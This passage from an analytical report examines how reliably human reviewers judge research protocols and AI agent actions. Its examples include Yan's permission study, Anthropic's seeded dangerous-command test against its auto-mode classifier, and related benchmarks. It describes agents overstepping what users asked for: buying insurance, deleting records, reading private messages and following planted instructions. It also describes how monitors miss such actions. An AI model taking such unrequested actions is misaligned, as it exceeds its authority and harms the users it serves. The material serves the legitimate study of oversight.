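Detailed criteria might help reviewers agree on the other questions too, but neither study tested this by giving criteria to only some reviewers. Pain may simply be easier to judge than the value of an experiment. It is easier to list which procedures count as severe than to specify how much knowledge justifies the death of fifty rats.

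### One protocol with many judges, or many protocols with two

Plous and Herzog's American study is a better guide than the WHEAT study to how reliable committees are in general, because reliability depends on whether reviewers can tell protocols apart. However, Plous and Herzog had only two verdicts on each protocol, while the WHEAT researchers had twelve on theirs.

To see why, let *p* be the share of all boards that would approve a particular protocol. Two boards drawn at random agree on that protocol with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Now let *P* be the average of *p* over all protocols, that is, the overall approval rate. If one averages the agreement over all protocols and corrects it for chance, the formula for kappa simplifies to

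kappa = (variance of *p* across protocols) / [*P*(1 − *P*)]

The numerator is the variance in the chance of approval across protocols. The denominator is the largest value this variance could take at the same overall approval rate, which it reaches when every protocol gets a unanimous verdict. Kappa is zero when all protocols have the same chance of approval, however high that chance is.

Here are three invented systems in which boards approve 75% of protocols overall:

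| How boards respond to protocols | Average pairwise agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of boards approve each protocol | 62.5% | 0 |
| All boards approve half the protocols and split evenly on the other half | 75% | 0.33 |
| All boards approve the same 75% of protocols and refuse the rest | 100% | 1 |

Sending one protocol to a thousand boards would give a very precise estimate of *p* for that protocol, but it wouldn't show how *p* varies across protocols. In the system in the middle row, a researcher who happened to choose an easy protocol would report 100% agreement, and one who chose a contested protocol would report 50%. Recruiting more boards would make both figures more precise but no closer to the true average of 75%. WHEAT was a contested protocol, so its 59% is probably nearer to the bottom of the range than to the middle.

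A researcher who instead sent each of 150 protocols to two boards would use only 300 reviews. In the middle system, the measured agreement would usually be within seven percentage points of 75%, and the researcher could also calculate kappa.

But two verdicts are weak evidence about any single protocol. If one board approves it and the other rejects it, boards in general might be evenly divided, or nine in ten might approve it. Finding out which, and why boards disagree, takes verdicts from many boards. The WHEAT study could trace the disagreement among its boards to opt-out consent because twelve of them had written about the same document.

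Goldman and Katz's 22 boards and three protocols fall between these designs, as do Dresser's 32 committees and four protocols. The variance formula also shows why kappa would be misleading for Goldman and Katz, whose protocols all deserved the same verdict. If 85% of boards had withheld approval from each protocol, pairwise agreement would have been about 75% and kappa would have been zero, although most boards had made the right decision. A researcher needs to include good protocols as well as bad ones to get a meaningful kappa and to measure false refusals.

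### Real trials at many hospitals

Before American institutions had to share a single review board, trials at several hospitals provided a natural test of agreement between boards, because each hospital's board reviewed the same protocol and made a real decision about it.

*Variation in Institutional Review Board Responses to a Standard Protocol for a Multicenter Clinical Trial* (Stair, Reed and colleagues, 2001) followed one protocol from a network of emergency departments through 44 boards in 17 states. Eight boards approved it with few changes or none. The boards asked for an average of 3.5 changes each. Ninety-one per cent wanted changes to the consent form, 45% to the study's logistics or supervision, and 43% to the research process. All 44 eventually approved the basic protocol, including the treatment and the criteria for choosing patients.

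Pairwise agreement on the final verdict was therefore 100%. Initial agreement was 70% if the eight easy approvals count as one verdict and the 36 other responses as another. Agreement among the WHEAT boards fell instead, probably because Gale and colleagues would not give up opt-out consent. When researchers do make the changes boards request, agreement on the final verdict doesn't show how much the boards differed over what the study should be.

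*Variability among Institutional Review Boards' Decisions within the Context of a Multicenter Trial* (Silverman, Hull and Sugarman, 2001) surveyed 16 boards that had reviewed a trial for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Such patients are often too ill to give consent. One board waived the requirement for informed consent, five allowed relatives to consent by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to take part. If the other eleven boards would all have refused consent by telephone, pairwise agreement on that point was 54%, compared with a minimum possible 47% for 16 boards.

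The consent forms also varied. The easiest suited readers at about the level of an American eighth-grader (age 13 or 14), and the hardest required more than a year of college. Only three of the 16 forms contained all the basic elements that federal regulations require, so 13 boards had approved incomplete forms. The regulations list these elements, and checking a form against the list is fairly mechanical, so this result reflects the boards' correctness as much as their agreement.

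A much larger survey found that boards also differed in how often they intervened. Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum studied boards at 61 institutions in the mid-1970s, according to a summary by the National Academies. Overall, boards changed half of all projects or asked for more information about them. But 14% of the boards modified every study they saw, and 22% modified no more than a third. The boards were reviewing different projects, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

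*Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) gathered 52 studies of how review burdens researchers and found that boards given identical protocols sometimes requested conflicting revisions. Researchers running a trial at several hospitals then have to use slightly different versions of the same study. Rosnow and colleagues cite work by Ceci, Peters and Plotkin in which one university often approved a proposal unchanged while another in the same city amended or rejected it.

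Who sits on the board may be part of the explanation. Rosnow and colleagues describe a survey in which Kimmel asked psychologists to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of hypothetical studies. Those who stressed the drawbacks were more often women, had more recent doctorates in fields such as counselling or school psychology, and worked in service jobs. Those who stressed the benefits were more often men who had older doctorates in basic research fields and worked in research. Kimmel surveyed individuals, so the results show only that a board's membership could affect its decisions. But at many boards, one or two members read a protocol closely and the others often adopt their recommendation without much discussion, so those members' personal leanings could have a large effect on the decision.

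In these studies, the final approval rate is a poor measure of how much boards agree. Boards that all approve a protocol with changes can still disagree about who may join the trial and whether participants must give consent first.

### Whether review protects anyone

Consistent boards would be of little use if their decisions did not make research safer. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, looked for evidence on this and found 43 studies of American boards. Most described how boards were organised, how they worked, how long they took or how much their decisions varied. They found no evidence that review protected research participants.

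Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum provided partial answers. They compared consent forms before and after boards modified them, and found no significant difference in average readability or completeness. This is discouraging because consent forms are what boards change most often. In the same survey, between 96% and 99% of board members and researchers agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. They may have been right for other reasons, such as researchers dropping dangerous ideas before applying, but not because consent forms improved.

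In the 1990s, a federal committee investigating the government's past radiation experiments on people also re-examined 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. About two-thirds of them involved radiation. Two people reviewed the documents for each study and rated it from 1 (no ethical concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). According to the National Academies, 68% of the studies scored 1 or 2, 18% scored 3, and 14% scored 4 or 5. All the studies with the worst ratings carried more than minimal risk. Typical problems included consent forms that suggested patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was very unlikely.

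If the committee's ratings were right, about one approved study in seven had a serious ethical problem that the original reviewers had missed or accepted. Plous and Herzog's results are a reason for caution, because a second group of reviewers will object to some approved protocols even if its judgment is no better than the first group's. The ratings were also based on documents, which may leave out safeguards that the researchers had in place, and a poor rating does not show that a patient was injured.

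Later research has mostly added detail about how boards work. Lidz and colleagues documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 board panels at ten large medical institutions. According to the summary in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels requested changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. Half the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, although federal rules require this. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce that risk.

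Members may have considered some of these points privately and seen no need to raise them. Even so, the pattern fits older evidence that boards spend much of their effort on the consent form, which is easy to mark up line by line, and less on the harder question of whether the study is worth its risks. A board could become very consistent about consent forms without getting better at stopping dangerous research.

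Research on animal committees has the same gap. Only a few of the 19 empirical studies Varga reviewed looked at outcomes, and those counted how many applications committees approved or modified, or examined whether researchers complied with decisions. Varga proposed measuring the animals' suffering instead. Under European rules that took effect in 2013, researchers must classify the expected severity of each procedure beforehand and later report the actual severity for each animal, so committees could in principle compare the two.

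The equivalent is difficult to do for human research because serious injuries are rare and, since nearly all medical research needs approval, there is no obvious group of unreviewed studies for comparison. Researchers could still measure intermediate results, such as whether participants understand a consent form better after a board has revised it, or how many known risks a protocol contains before and after review.

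In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that health officials examine ways to measure how effective review boards are. It also found that independent boards, which do not belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research, handled 48% of reviews of certain investigational drug studies in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Without a measure of effectiveness, regulators cannot tell how that shift has affected participants' safety.

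## Thirty-four users judging the same agent actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people in a position much closer to Ruth's and Peter's than an ethics board is. Each of 113 participants supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day. Thirty-four of them had to allow or deny every action on their own, which gives 34 verdicts on each of 18 actions. They took about eight seconds per action.

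### The simulated day

Yan recruited the participants online in August 2026. All lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. In the simulation, the agent sorted out their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening. Each permission prompt described one action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, above buttons marked Allow and Deny. The simulation used no real money or accounts.

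Eleven of the 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks. These included searching the inbox for trip confirmations, booking a ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other seven were overreach actions, which went beyond what the user had asked for. They resulted from excessive helpfulness, not from anyone hacking or tricking the agent. Participants did not see which actions Yan had labelled as overreach.

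The study compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 people judged every action. In the second, an AI model approved eight required actions beforehand, and each of 44 people judged the other ten, including all seven overreach actions. In the third, 35 people wrote general rules before the day began. The first group is best for measuring agreement because everyone in it judged every action.

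| Overreach action | Approvals out of 34 | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 | 79% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 | 53% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 | 53% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 | 53% |
| Read private messages | 12 | 53% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 | 55% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 | 66% |

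Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport. For each of the other six actions, most people refused, but between a fifth and a third approved. As many people approved permanently deleting a work record as approved a small purchase.

If every overreach action deserved refusal, the group had a catch rate of 60% (142 of 238) and a false refusal rate of 6% (22 of the 374 required actions). These are almost exactly the rates of the invented approver Peter. The 34 people were therefore right on 81% of their verdicts, compared with 61% for someone who allows everything.

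### From approvals to kappa

Twelve people approved the travel insurance and 22 refused it. The approvals give 12 × 11 = 132 matching pairs and the refusals give 22 × 21 = 462, out of 34 × 33 = 1,122 pairs in total, so pairwise agreement is 594 / 1,122, or 53%. For the call to the airport, the same calculation gives (30 × 29 + 4 × 3) / 1,122, or 79%.

Agreement averaged 58.8% over the seven actions. The lowest possible figure for 34 people is 48%, which occurs when they split evenly, so the group was not far from an even split. The average is close to the 59% for the twelve boards that judged the WHEAT trial, but this coincidence means little.

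To correct for chance, one needs the overall approval rate, which was 96 out of 238, or 40.3%. Two people who each approve 40.3% of actions at random would agree on 0.403² + 0.597² = 51.9% of them. Fleiss's kappa is therefore

(0.588 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.14

Even this low value depends on a single action, the call to the airport. Without it, average agreement falls to 55.5% and the approval rate to 32.4%. Chance agreement is then 56.2%, slightly higher than the observed agreement, so kappa is −0.02.

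Kappa is so low because approval hardly varied among the remaining six actions, which got between 7 and 12 approvals each. If all six had the same probability of being approved, luck alone would produce at least that much variation. So knowing whether the action was reading private messages or buying a lounge pass would hardly have helped predict a participant's answer.

The 44 people in the group with automated review judged the same seven actions, with similar results. Their average agreement was 55% and kappa was 0.09, or about −0.01 excluding the call to the airport.

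Seven actions are too few to estimate kappa precisely. Yan wrote them, and another author could easily have included one or two that nearly everyone would reject, such as emailing the user's passwords to a stranger. That would have raised kappa considerably. The kappa of zero applies to this set of actions, most of which were presumptuous but not outrageous.

The totals also don't show what kind of noise this was. Each of four quite different actions got twelve approvals. These could have come from the same twelve people each time, which would point to level noise, or from a different twelve, which would point to pattern or occasion noise. Fleiss's kappa is the same in both cases. No participant judged an action twice, so the study can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise either.

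### How the mix of actions changes the result

The 34 participants look much more reliable if the calculation includes the eleven required actions. They approved these 352 out of 374 times (94.1%), an average of 32 approvals per action. Yan gives the average but not the count for each action, so the calculation needs an assumption about how the 22 refusals were spread across the actions.

If exactly 32 of the 34 users approved each required action, pairwise agreement on those actions would be 89%, and average agreement over all 18 actions would be 77%. The overall approval rate is 73%, so chance agreement is 61% and kappa would be 0.41. This is the lowest possible kappa, because the 22 refusals are spread evenly across the required actions. If all 22 had fallen on one required action, kappa would have been 0.52.

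| Actions included | Pairwise agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Six overreach actions, without the call to the airport | 55% | −0.02 |
| All seven overreach actions | 59% | 0.14 |
| All 18 actions | 77% | 0.41 |
| Hypothetical mix with one overreach action in 100 | 88% | 0.03 |

The first three rows are based on the same set of answers. Participants could usually tell a requested action from an unrequested one, and the kappa of 0.41 mostly reflects that. They did not agree on which unrequested actions to accept, which is why kappa is so low when it excludes the required actions.

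The last row shows what would happen if people approved each type of action at the rates Yan found but overreach were rare, as it may be in ordinary use. Agreement would rise and kappa would fall almost to zero, as in the invented examples with few dangerous prompts. An investigator could therefore report anything from no reliability to fairly good reliability for these 34 people by choosing which actions to show them. A kappa for approvers means little unless the investigator also reports what share of the actions should have been refused and how obvious it was that they should be.

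### What the task authorised and what the user wanted

Yan distinguishes between whether the assigned task required an action and whether the participant wants the agent to do such things automatically, ask first or never do them. These two standards for judging an action can conflict. Someone may want the agent to ask before booking a ride that the task clearly requires, and someone else may be pleased with travel insurance they never requested.

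The 34 participants gave 612 verdicts, of which 118 (19%) were wrong by the task standard. Their disagreement rate of 23% alone implies only that at least 11.5% of verdicts were wrong. The actual error rate is higher because participants shared many errors, especially the 30 approvals of the call to the airport.

By the preference standard, far fewer of the answers may have been errors. The participants were answering for themselves, and two people can reasonably disagree about a lounge pass. It is also hard to call 30 of the 34 mistaken for letting an assistant confirm their flight. They may have seen the call as a normal part of getting them to the airport, in which case the label is stricter than most users' understanding of their own request.

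Other evidence also suggests that people interpret requests broadly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked three computer science students when an agent should act and when it should check with the user first. Twelve pairs of scenarios differed only in whether the user had requested the action. For example, the agent proposed the same calendar change after being told to move a meeting and after being told only to look for conflicts. The students voted to let the agent act in 81% of cases when the user had requested the action and in 53% when the user had not. The ten AI models in the study were much stricter, and their rates of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points without a request.

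People may agree that an action goes beyond a request but disagree about whether they want it. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), two people judged whether an agent's possible next step would meet a need the task had never mentioned. They agreed on 88% of 98 items (0.76 after correction for chance). They showed no comparable agreement on which of two steps they preferred. This difference could be peculiar to these two raters, but it fits Yan's results well.

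If people disagreed only because their preferences differed, each person's verdicts should match what they said earlier. Before the simulated day, participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Among the 34 who judged every action, what the agent ended up doing matched these answers about 75% of the time.

Some members of the group that wrote rules had said that the agent should never take a certain kind of overreach action, but later wrote a rule that made it ask for approval. In 24 of 56 such cases (43%), the participant then approved the action. Seventeen of the 35 participants did this at least once. The 43% probably overstates how often people in general would abandon such a refusal, because the 56 cases leave out people who stuck to "never" in their rule. The system blocked those actions without asking.

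The wording may also have affected the answers. The earlier question about money described an assistant that looks through the user's financial accounts, "which you didn't ask it to open". The prompt during the day said only that the agent wanted to read recent bank transactions. Some participants may have reconsidered once they saw a use for the information, which is a change of preference. Others may not have noticed that they had never asked the agent to do this, which is an error about the task. Yan did not collect participants' reasons, so he could not tell these two explanations apart.

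Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, come closer to separating them. They asked 203 Americans which data an imaginary assistant needed for various requests and whether they would share the data. When the data were unnecessary, participants who recognised this still agreed to share in about 38% of cases, which looks like preference or indifference. Participants who wrongly thought the data were necessary agreed in 78% of cases. Trust may explain part of this 40-point gap, since people who trust the assistant more may also be more likely to think that it needs the data. But the size of the gap suggests that errors about the task lead to many approvals.

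In the same study, agreement between participants varied widely with the type of data. They split almost evenly over sharing account credentials, so two chosen at random would agree about half the time. For music listening history, Wu and colleagues' figures imply agreement of about 97%. Individuals were often consistent in their own choices. Around 85% of participants allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and smart home requests, but only about a third to two-fifths did so for shopping, finance and travel.

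Both preference and error therefore seem to contribute to the low agreement among Yan's 34 participants, though their verdicts don't show how much each contributes. When people approve actions on an employer's behalf, the task standard or the employer's policy should determine their verdicts, so differences due to preference would count as errors too.

### Rules written in advance

Having people decide beforehand is one possible remedy for inconsistent answers to individual prompts. The 35 participants in the third group wrote one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule set whether the agent would act automatically, ask first or never act. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran without a prompt.

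This group blocked 40% of the overreach actions, compared with 60% among the people who judged every action and 54% among those with automated review. After adjustment, the gaps were 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points (3 to 26), respectively. Only the first gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so most decisions came back to them as prompts during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 had run automatically.

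Participants with rules approved 67% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. This comparison has a selection problem because people whose rule for private information was "never" saw no prompts about bank transactions or messages, so those who did see them were probably less strict than average. "Allow" rules removed some lenient people too, but covered only 15 overreach actions, compared with 31 for "never" rules.

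This kind of selection cannot explain the difference in blocking, though, because the 40% and 60% count all seven actions for every participant, including actions that a rule settled. Another problem affects both comparisons, because Yan assigned the initial participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group with rules. Only 16 of that group's 35 members were therefore randomly assigned. Among the 94 participants from the initial recruitment, the gap between the group with rules and the group that judged everything was 25 points (10 to 40), so the late additions do not appear to have caused the gap.

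The reason people with rules approved more is unclear. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so approval fatigue is not an obvious explanation. Perhaps writing a cautious rule made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but the study did not test this. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, which suggests that users would not notice the weaker protection.

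Choosing "ask" was often sensible because the categories were so broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport. Before writing the rules, participants answered two questions about each category. Their two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases, and they chose "ask" in 53 of those.

This does not explain people's choices on the rule for private information, since every action in that category was overreach. "Never" would have stopped all of those actions without blocking any acceptable ones, but 23 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow", though they could not have known what the agent would try. Pairwise agreement on this rule was 50%. It was about 78% for the rules on spending and on sending or publishing, where 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask", but they agreed only to postpone the decision.

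The study tested only one set of four coarse rules on one scripted day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes, so it does not show that rules in general are weaker than prompts. More specific rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients, might have settled more decisions. People may also be more careless with an imaginary bank account than with their own, though this applies to all three groups. Since Yan excluded software workers, the results may not apply to programmers who supervise coding agents.

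### Agreement in labelled datasets

Researchers who test agents, or the automatic systems that monitor them, often need labels for which actions are acceptable. When people provide these labels, how often they agree is another source of evidence. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for 125 agent actions judged by three personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Turan acknowledges that the reviewers were simulated and treats them as a stand-in for human reviewers. But how much they disagree depends on how differently the prompts describe them, so the figure is no evidence of how often three real approvers would agree.

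Pochampally's three students labelled 156 scenarios, and each pair agreed 74% to 80% of the time on whether the agent should act or do something else, such as ask for permission. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.54. Average agreement was 77%, the same as for Yan's 34 participants over all 18 actions, whose kappa was only about 0.41. The students voted to act 45% of the time, whereas Yan's participants approved 73% of actions, so chance accounts for less of the students' agreement.

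Agreement was somewhat higher in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), where three volunteers judged whether a user had authorised each of 106 changes that an office agent could make to emails, calendars and support tickets. They answered yes, no or unsure, with a kappa of 0.63. The volunteers chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the 106 changes had no clear majority for yes or no. Permission prompts usually have no "unsure" button, so an approver with the same doubts has to either approve or reject the change.

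On the 78 changes with a clear majority, the majority judgment matched the benchmark's fixed rules 72 times. The other six changes were all unauthorised under the rules, but most volunteers accepted them. As with the call to the airport, people were more permissive than the formal definition of the task.

The highest agreement comes from studies that give annotators detailed instructions. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer, and reached a kappa of 0.84. They had a written checklist with definitions and examples, and were told to accept any action that could plausibly support the user's task. They disagreed mainly about how serious a harm was. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators with safety criteria written for each case gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 complete agent runs (97%). Agreement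 can be lower even with written criteria. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether agents had respected stated limits on their authority, and agreed on 128 of 160 runs (80%).

The kappa of 0.84 is probably well above what approvers would achieve, even with the same checklist. Forty-four per cent of the actions were unacceptable, and a near-even split like this tends to raise kappa. More than half of the unacceptable actions involved an agent obeying malicious instructions that someone had planted on the screen, which is easier to condemn than an unrequested insurance policy. Ning and colleagues' annotators could also see a screenshot taken just after each action, whereas an approver must decide before the action takes effect.

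## One dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers

The actions that divided Yan's participants were mostly presumptuous, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested. Anthropic studied plainly dangerous commands, which should be easier to judge. In its study, published on 7 August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw one such command while using a coding agent, and only 143 refused it. The classifier that replaces the human approver in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands.

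### The swapped prompt

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it could do no damage.

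The swapped prompt is a seeded item, a test case with a known right answer that is mixed in with real ones without reviewers knowing which it is. Seeded items are used to calculate a catch rate, which cannot be calculated from ordinary usage records. Testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (95% confidence interval, 12% to 16%), and the classifier caught it 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

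Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. In ordinary use, Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, they noticed the danger some of the time, since their 13.6% refusal rate for the dangerous command is well above 3%. After 50 prompts, however, they refused the dangerous command hardly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts in general.

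### Agreement on the wrong answer

Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command and 143 refused it, so pairwise agreement is 76.5%. In almost all the matching pairs, both testers approved. Both refused in only 1.8% of all pairs.

Yan's participants also agreed about 77% of the time across all 18 actions in their study, and 81% of their verdicts were right by the task standard. Only 14% of the testers' verdicts were right, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how accurate a group's verdicts are.

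Pairs of testers disagreed 23.5% of the time, which implies that at least 11.7% of the answers were wrong. That minimum is far below the actual error rate of 86.4% because many testers made the same mistake, and disagreement doesn't reveal shared mistakes, however many testers take part.

Agreement also rose as performance got worse:

| Testers | Refused the command | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
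| Early in a session | about 17% | 72% |
| All 1,053 | 13.6% | 77% |
| After 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 90% |

A company that monitored only agreement would think its approvers were becoming more reliable over the course of a session.

These calculations treat the dangerous commands as one item, but Anthropic does not give their wording or say how many different ones it used. If it used several and some were more obviously dangerous than others, testers would have refused the obvious ones more often and the rest even less often. Two testers who saw the same command would then agree more than 77% of the time, so 77% is roughly a minimum.

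### Testers compared with the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two cells follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refuses** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approves** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

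The tester and the classifier gave the same verdict in 247 of 1,053 cases (23.5%). The agreement expected by chance is 21.6%, given how often each refused. Kappa is (0.235 − 0.216) / (1 − 0.216), or about 0.02.

Testers were slightly more likely to refuse commands that the classifier also found dangerous. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused (96%), compared with 800 of the 910 that they approved (88%), and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Because the classifier blocked far more commands than the testers refused, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.04 even if the classifier had blocked all 143, so the low kappa does not show that their judgments were unrelated.

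The testers and the classifier disagreed almost entirely because the classifier was stricter. They disagreed on 806 commands, and the classifier blocked 794 more than the testers did, which leaves only 12 disagreements that strictness doesn't explain. The animal research committees, by contrast, disagreed about which protocols to refuse.

The testers were also little use as a second check. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, they refused six.

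### How far the result applies outside the test

Testers have little to lose if a command deletes every file in an artificial environment, so some may have recognised the danger and ignored it. They might be more careful with their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and the study cannot show which effect was larger.

Each tester saw only one seeded item. The 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven is vigilant and would catch nearly every such command, or that every tester catches about one in seven. To choose good approvers, an employer would need to know which is true, and finding out requires testing each person on several seeded items.

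The missing wording of the commands is a more serious gap, because without it outsiders cannot judge how much knowledge a refusal required. Anyone who can read a command to delete a whole disk can see that it is dangerous, but seeing the danger of `git clean -fdx` requires knowing what the `x` does. Outsiders also cannot tell much about the testers' knowledge, since the announcement calls them professional testers but its chart, reproduced by Willison (2026), calls them paid developers.

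Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and argues in the same announcement that auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption. That interest is no reason to think the counts are wrong, but Anthropic chose the commands, the comparison and what to publish.

The comparison is with typical testers, so it does not show that the classifier is safer than a careful person. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, and the company wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The 83% catch rate in that test is close to the 89% in August, and with only 52 actions the difference could easily be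 chance.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the classifier missed considerably more than the company's figure of 17%, partly because it did not check file edits. Neither criticism gives a reason to think that people would have caught more.

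Evidence from real sessions is consistent with the experiment, but weaker. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and may use manual approval for riskier work. The percentages would also differ if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

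### An independent comparison

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions, six of them unsafe. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, denied 54 of the 120 unsafe requests. They had a false refusal rate of 8% and a catch rate of 45%, more than three times the testers' catch rate.

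The volunteers' task was probably no easier. In two-thirds of the unsafe requests, the action looked acceptable on its own and was wrong only because of an earlier step. For example, an agent might send a permitted recipient a file that it had built from data the user wanted to keep private.

But the volunteers only had to review, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on each decision. Half of what they saw was unsafe, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers were working on a coding task, and the dangerous command appeared among many harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, and they recommend that future studies vary how common these requests are. Until then, the 45% is best read as what people can do when they expect unsafe requests, and the 13.6% as closer to what they do when they don't.

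People also wrongly approve some actions because the prompt leaves out information. Another 20 volunteers saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They approved 33% of the unsafe requests, compared with 55% for those who saw the conventional prompt. They also refused slightly more of the safe ones.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

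In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. If both figures measure the same thing, the refusal rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands. The group of users answering prompts had also changed, because some had switched to auto mode.

An approval rate alone cannot show carelessness. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests deserve refusal. One approver refuses all 10 and 20 harmless requests. Another refuses only one of the 10 and 29 harmless requests. Both approve 97% of requests, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of 10%. A 97% approval rate proves that approvers wrongly approved some requests only if more than 3% of requests deserved refusal.

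The share that deserves refusal may well be lower than that. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. It approved 99.1% of real requests from agents inside the company to act outside their restricted workspace, and it refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which agents overstepped. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly everything it ordinarily sees and still catch most dangerous actions. By that standard, a 97% approval rate is not suspiciously high, and human approvers may even be refusing too many harmless requests.

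The seeded command shows that people who approve most prompts can also approve ones they shouldn't, at least in a test environment. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show this, because excellent reviewing could also produce it.

The approval rate also leaves out every action that users let the agent take without asking. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of Codex users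 inside OpenAI.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect of the action clear (a few cases involved both). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. These reports don't measure how often approvers fail, since nobody files a report when a prompt works, but they do show that many failures happen without anyone carelessly approving a prompt.

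People who approve everything in advance may still pay attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. The approval rate does not include interruptions, which are a kind of refusal.

### What the rejected plans add

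The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of plans. They are evidently willing to say no to Claude, so general deference or a dislike of interrupting the agent can't fully explain why they approve 97% of the prompts. Something about the prompts themselves must matter, such as how often they appear, how little they explain or how rarely anything is wrong.

The two dialogs also let people object to different things. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and concluded that permission systems should distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Someone who dislikes the agent's approach can say so when it presents a plan, but may have nothing left to object to by the time it asks to run the plan's fifteenth command.

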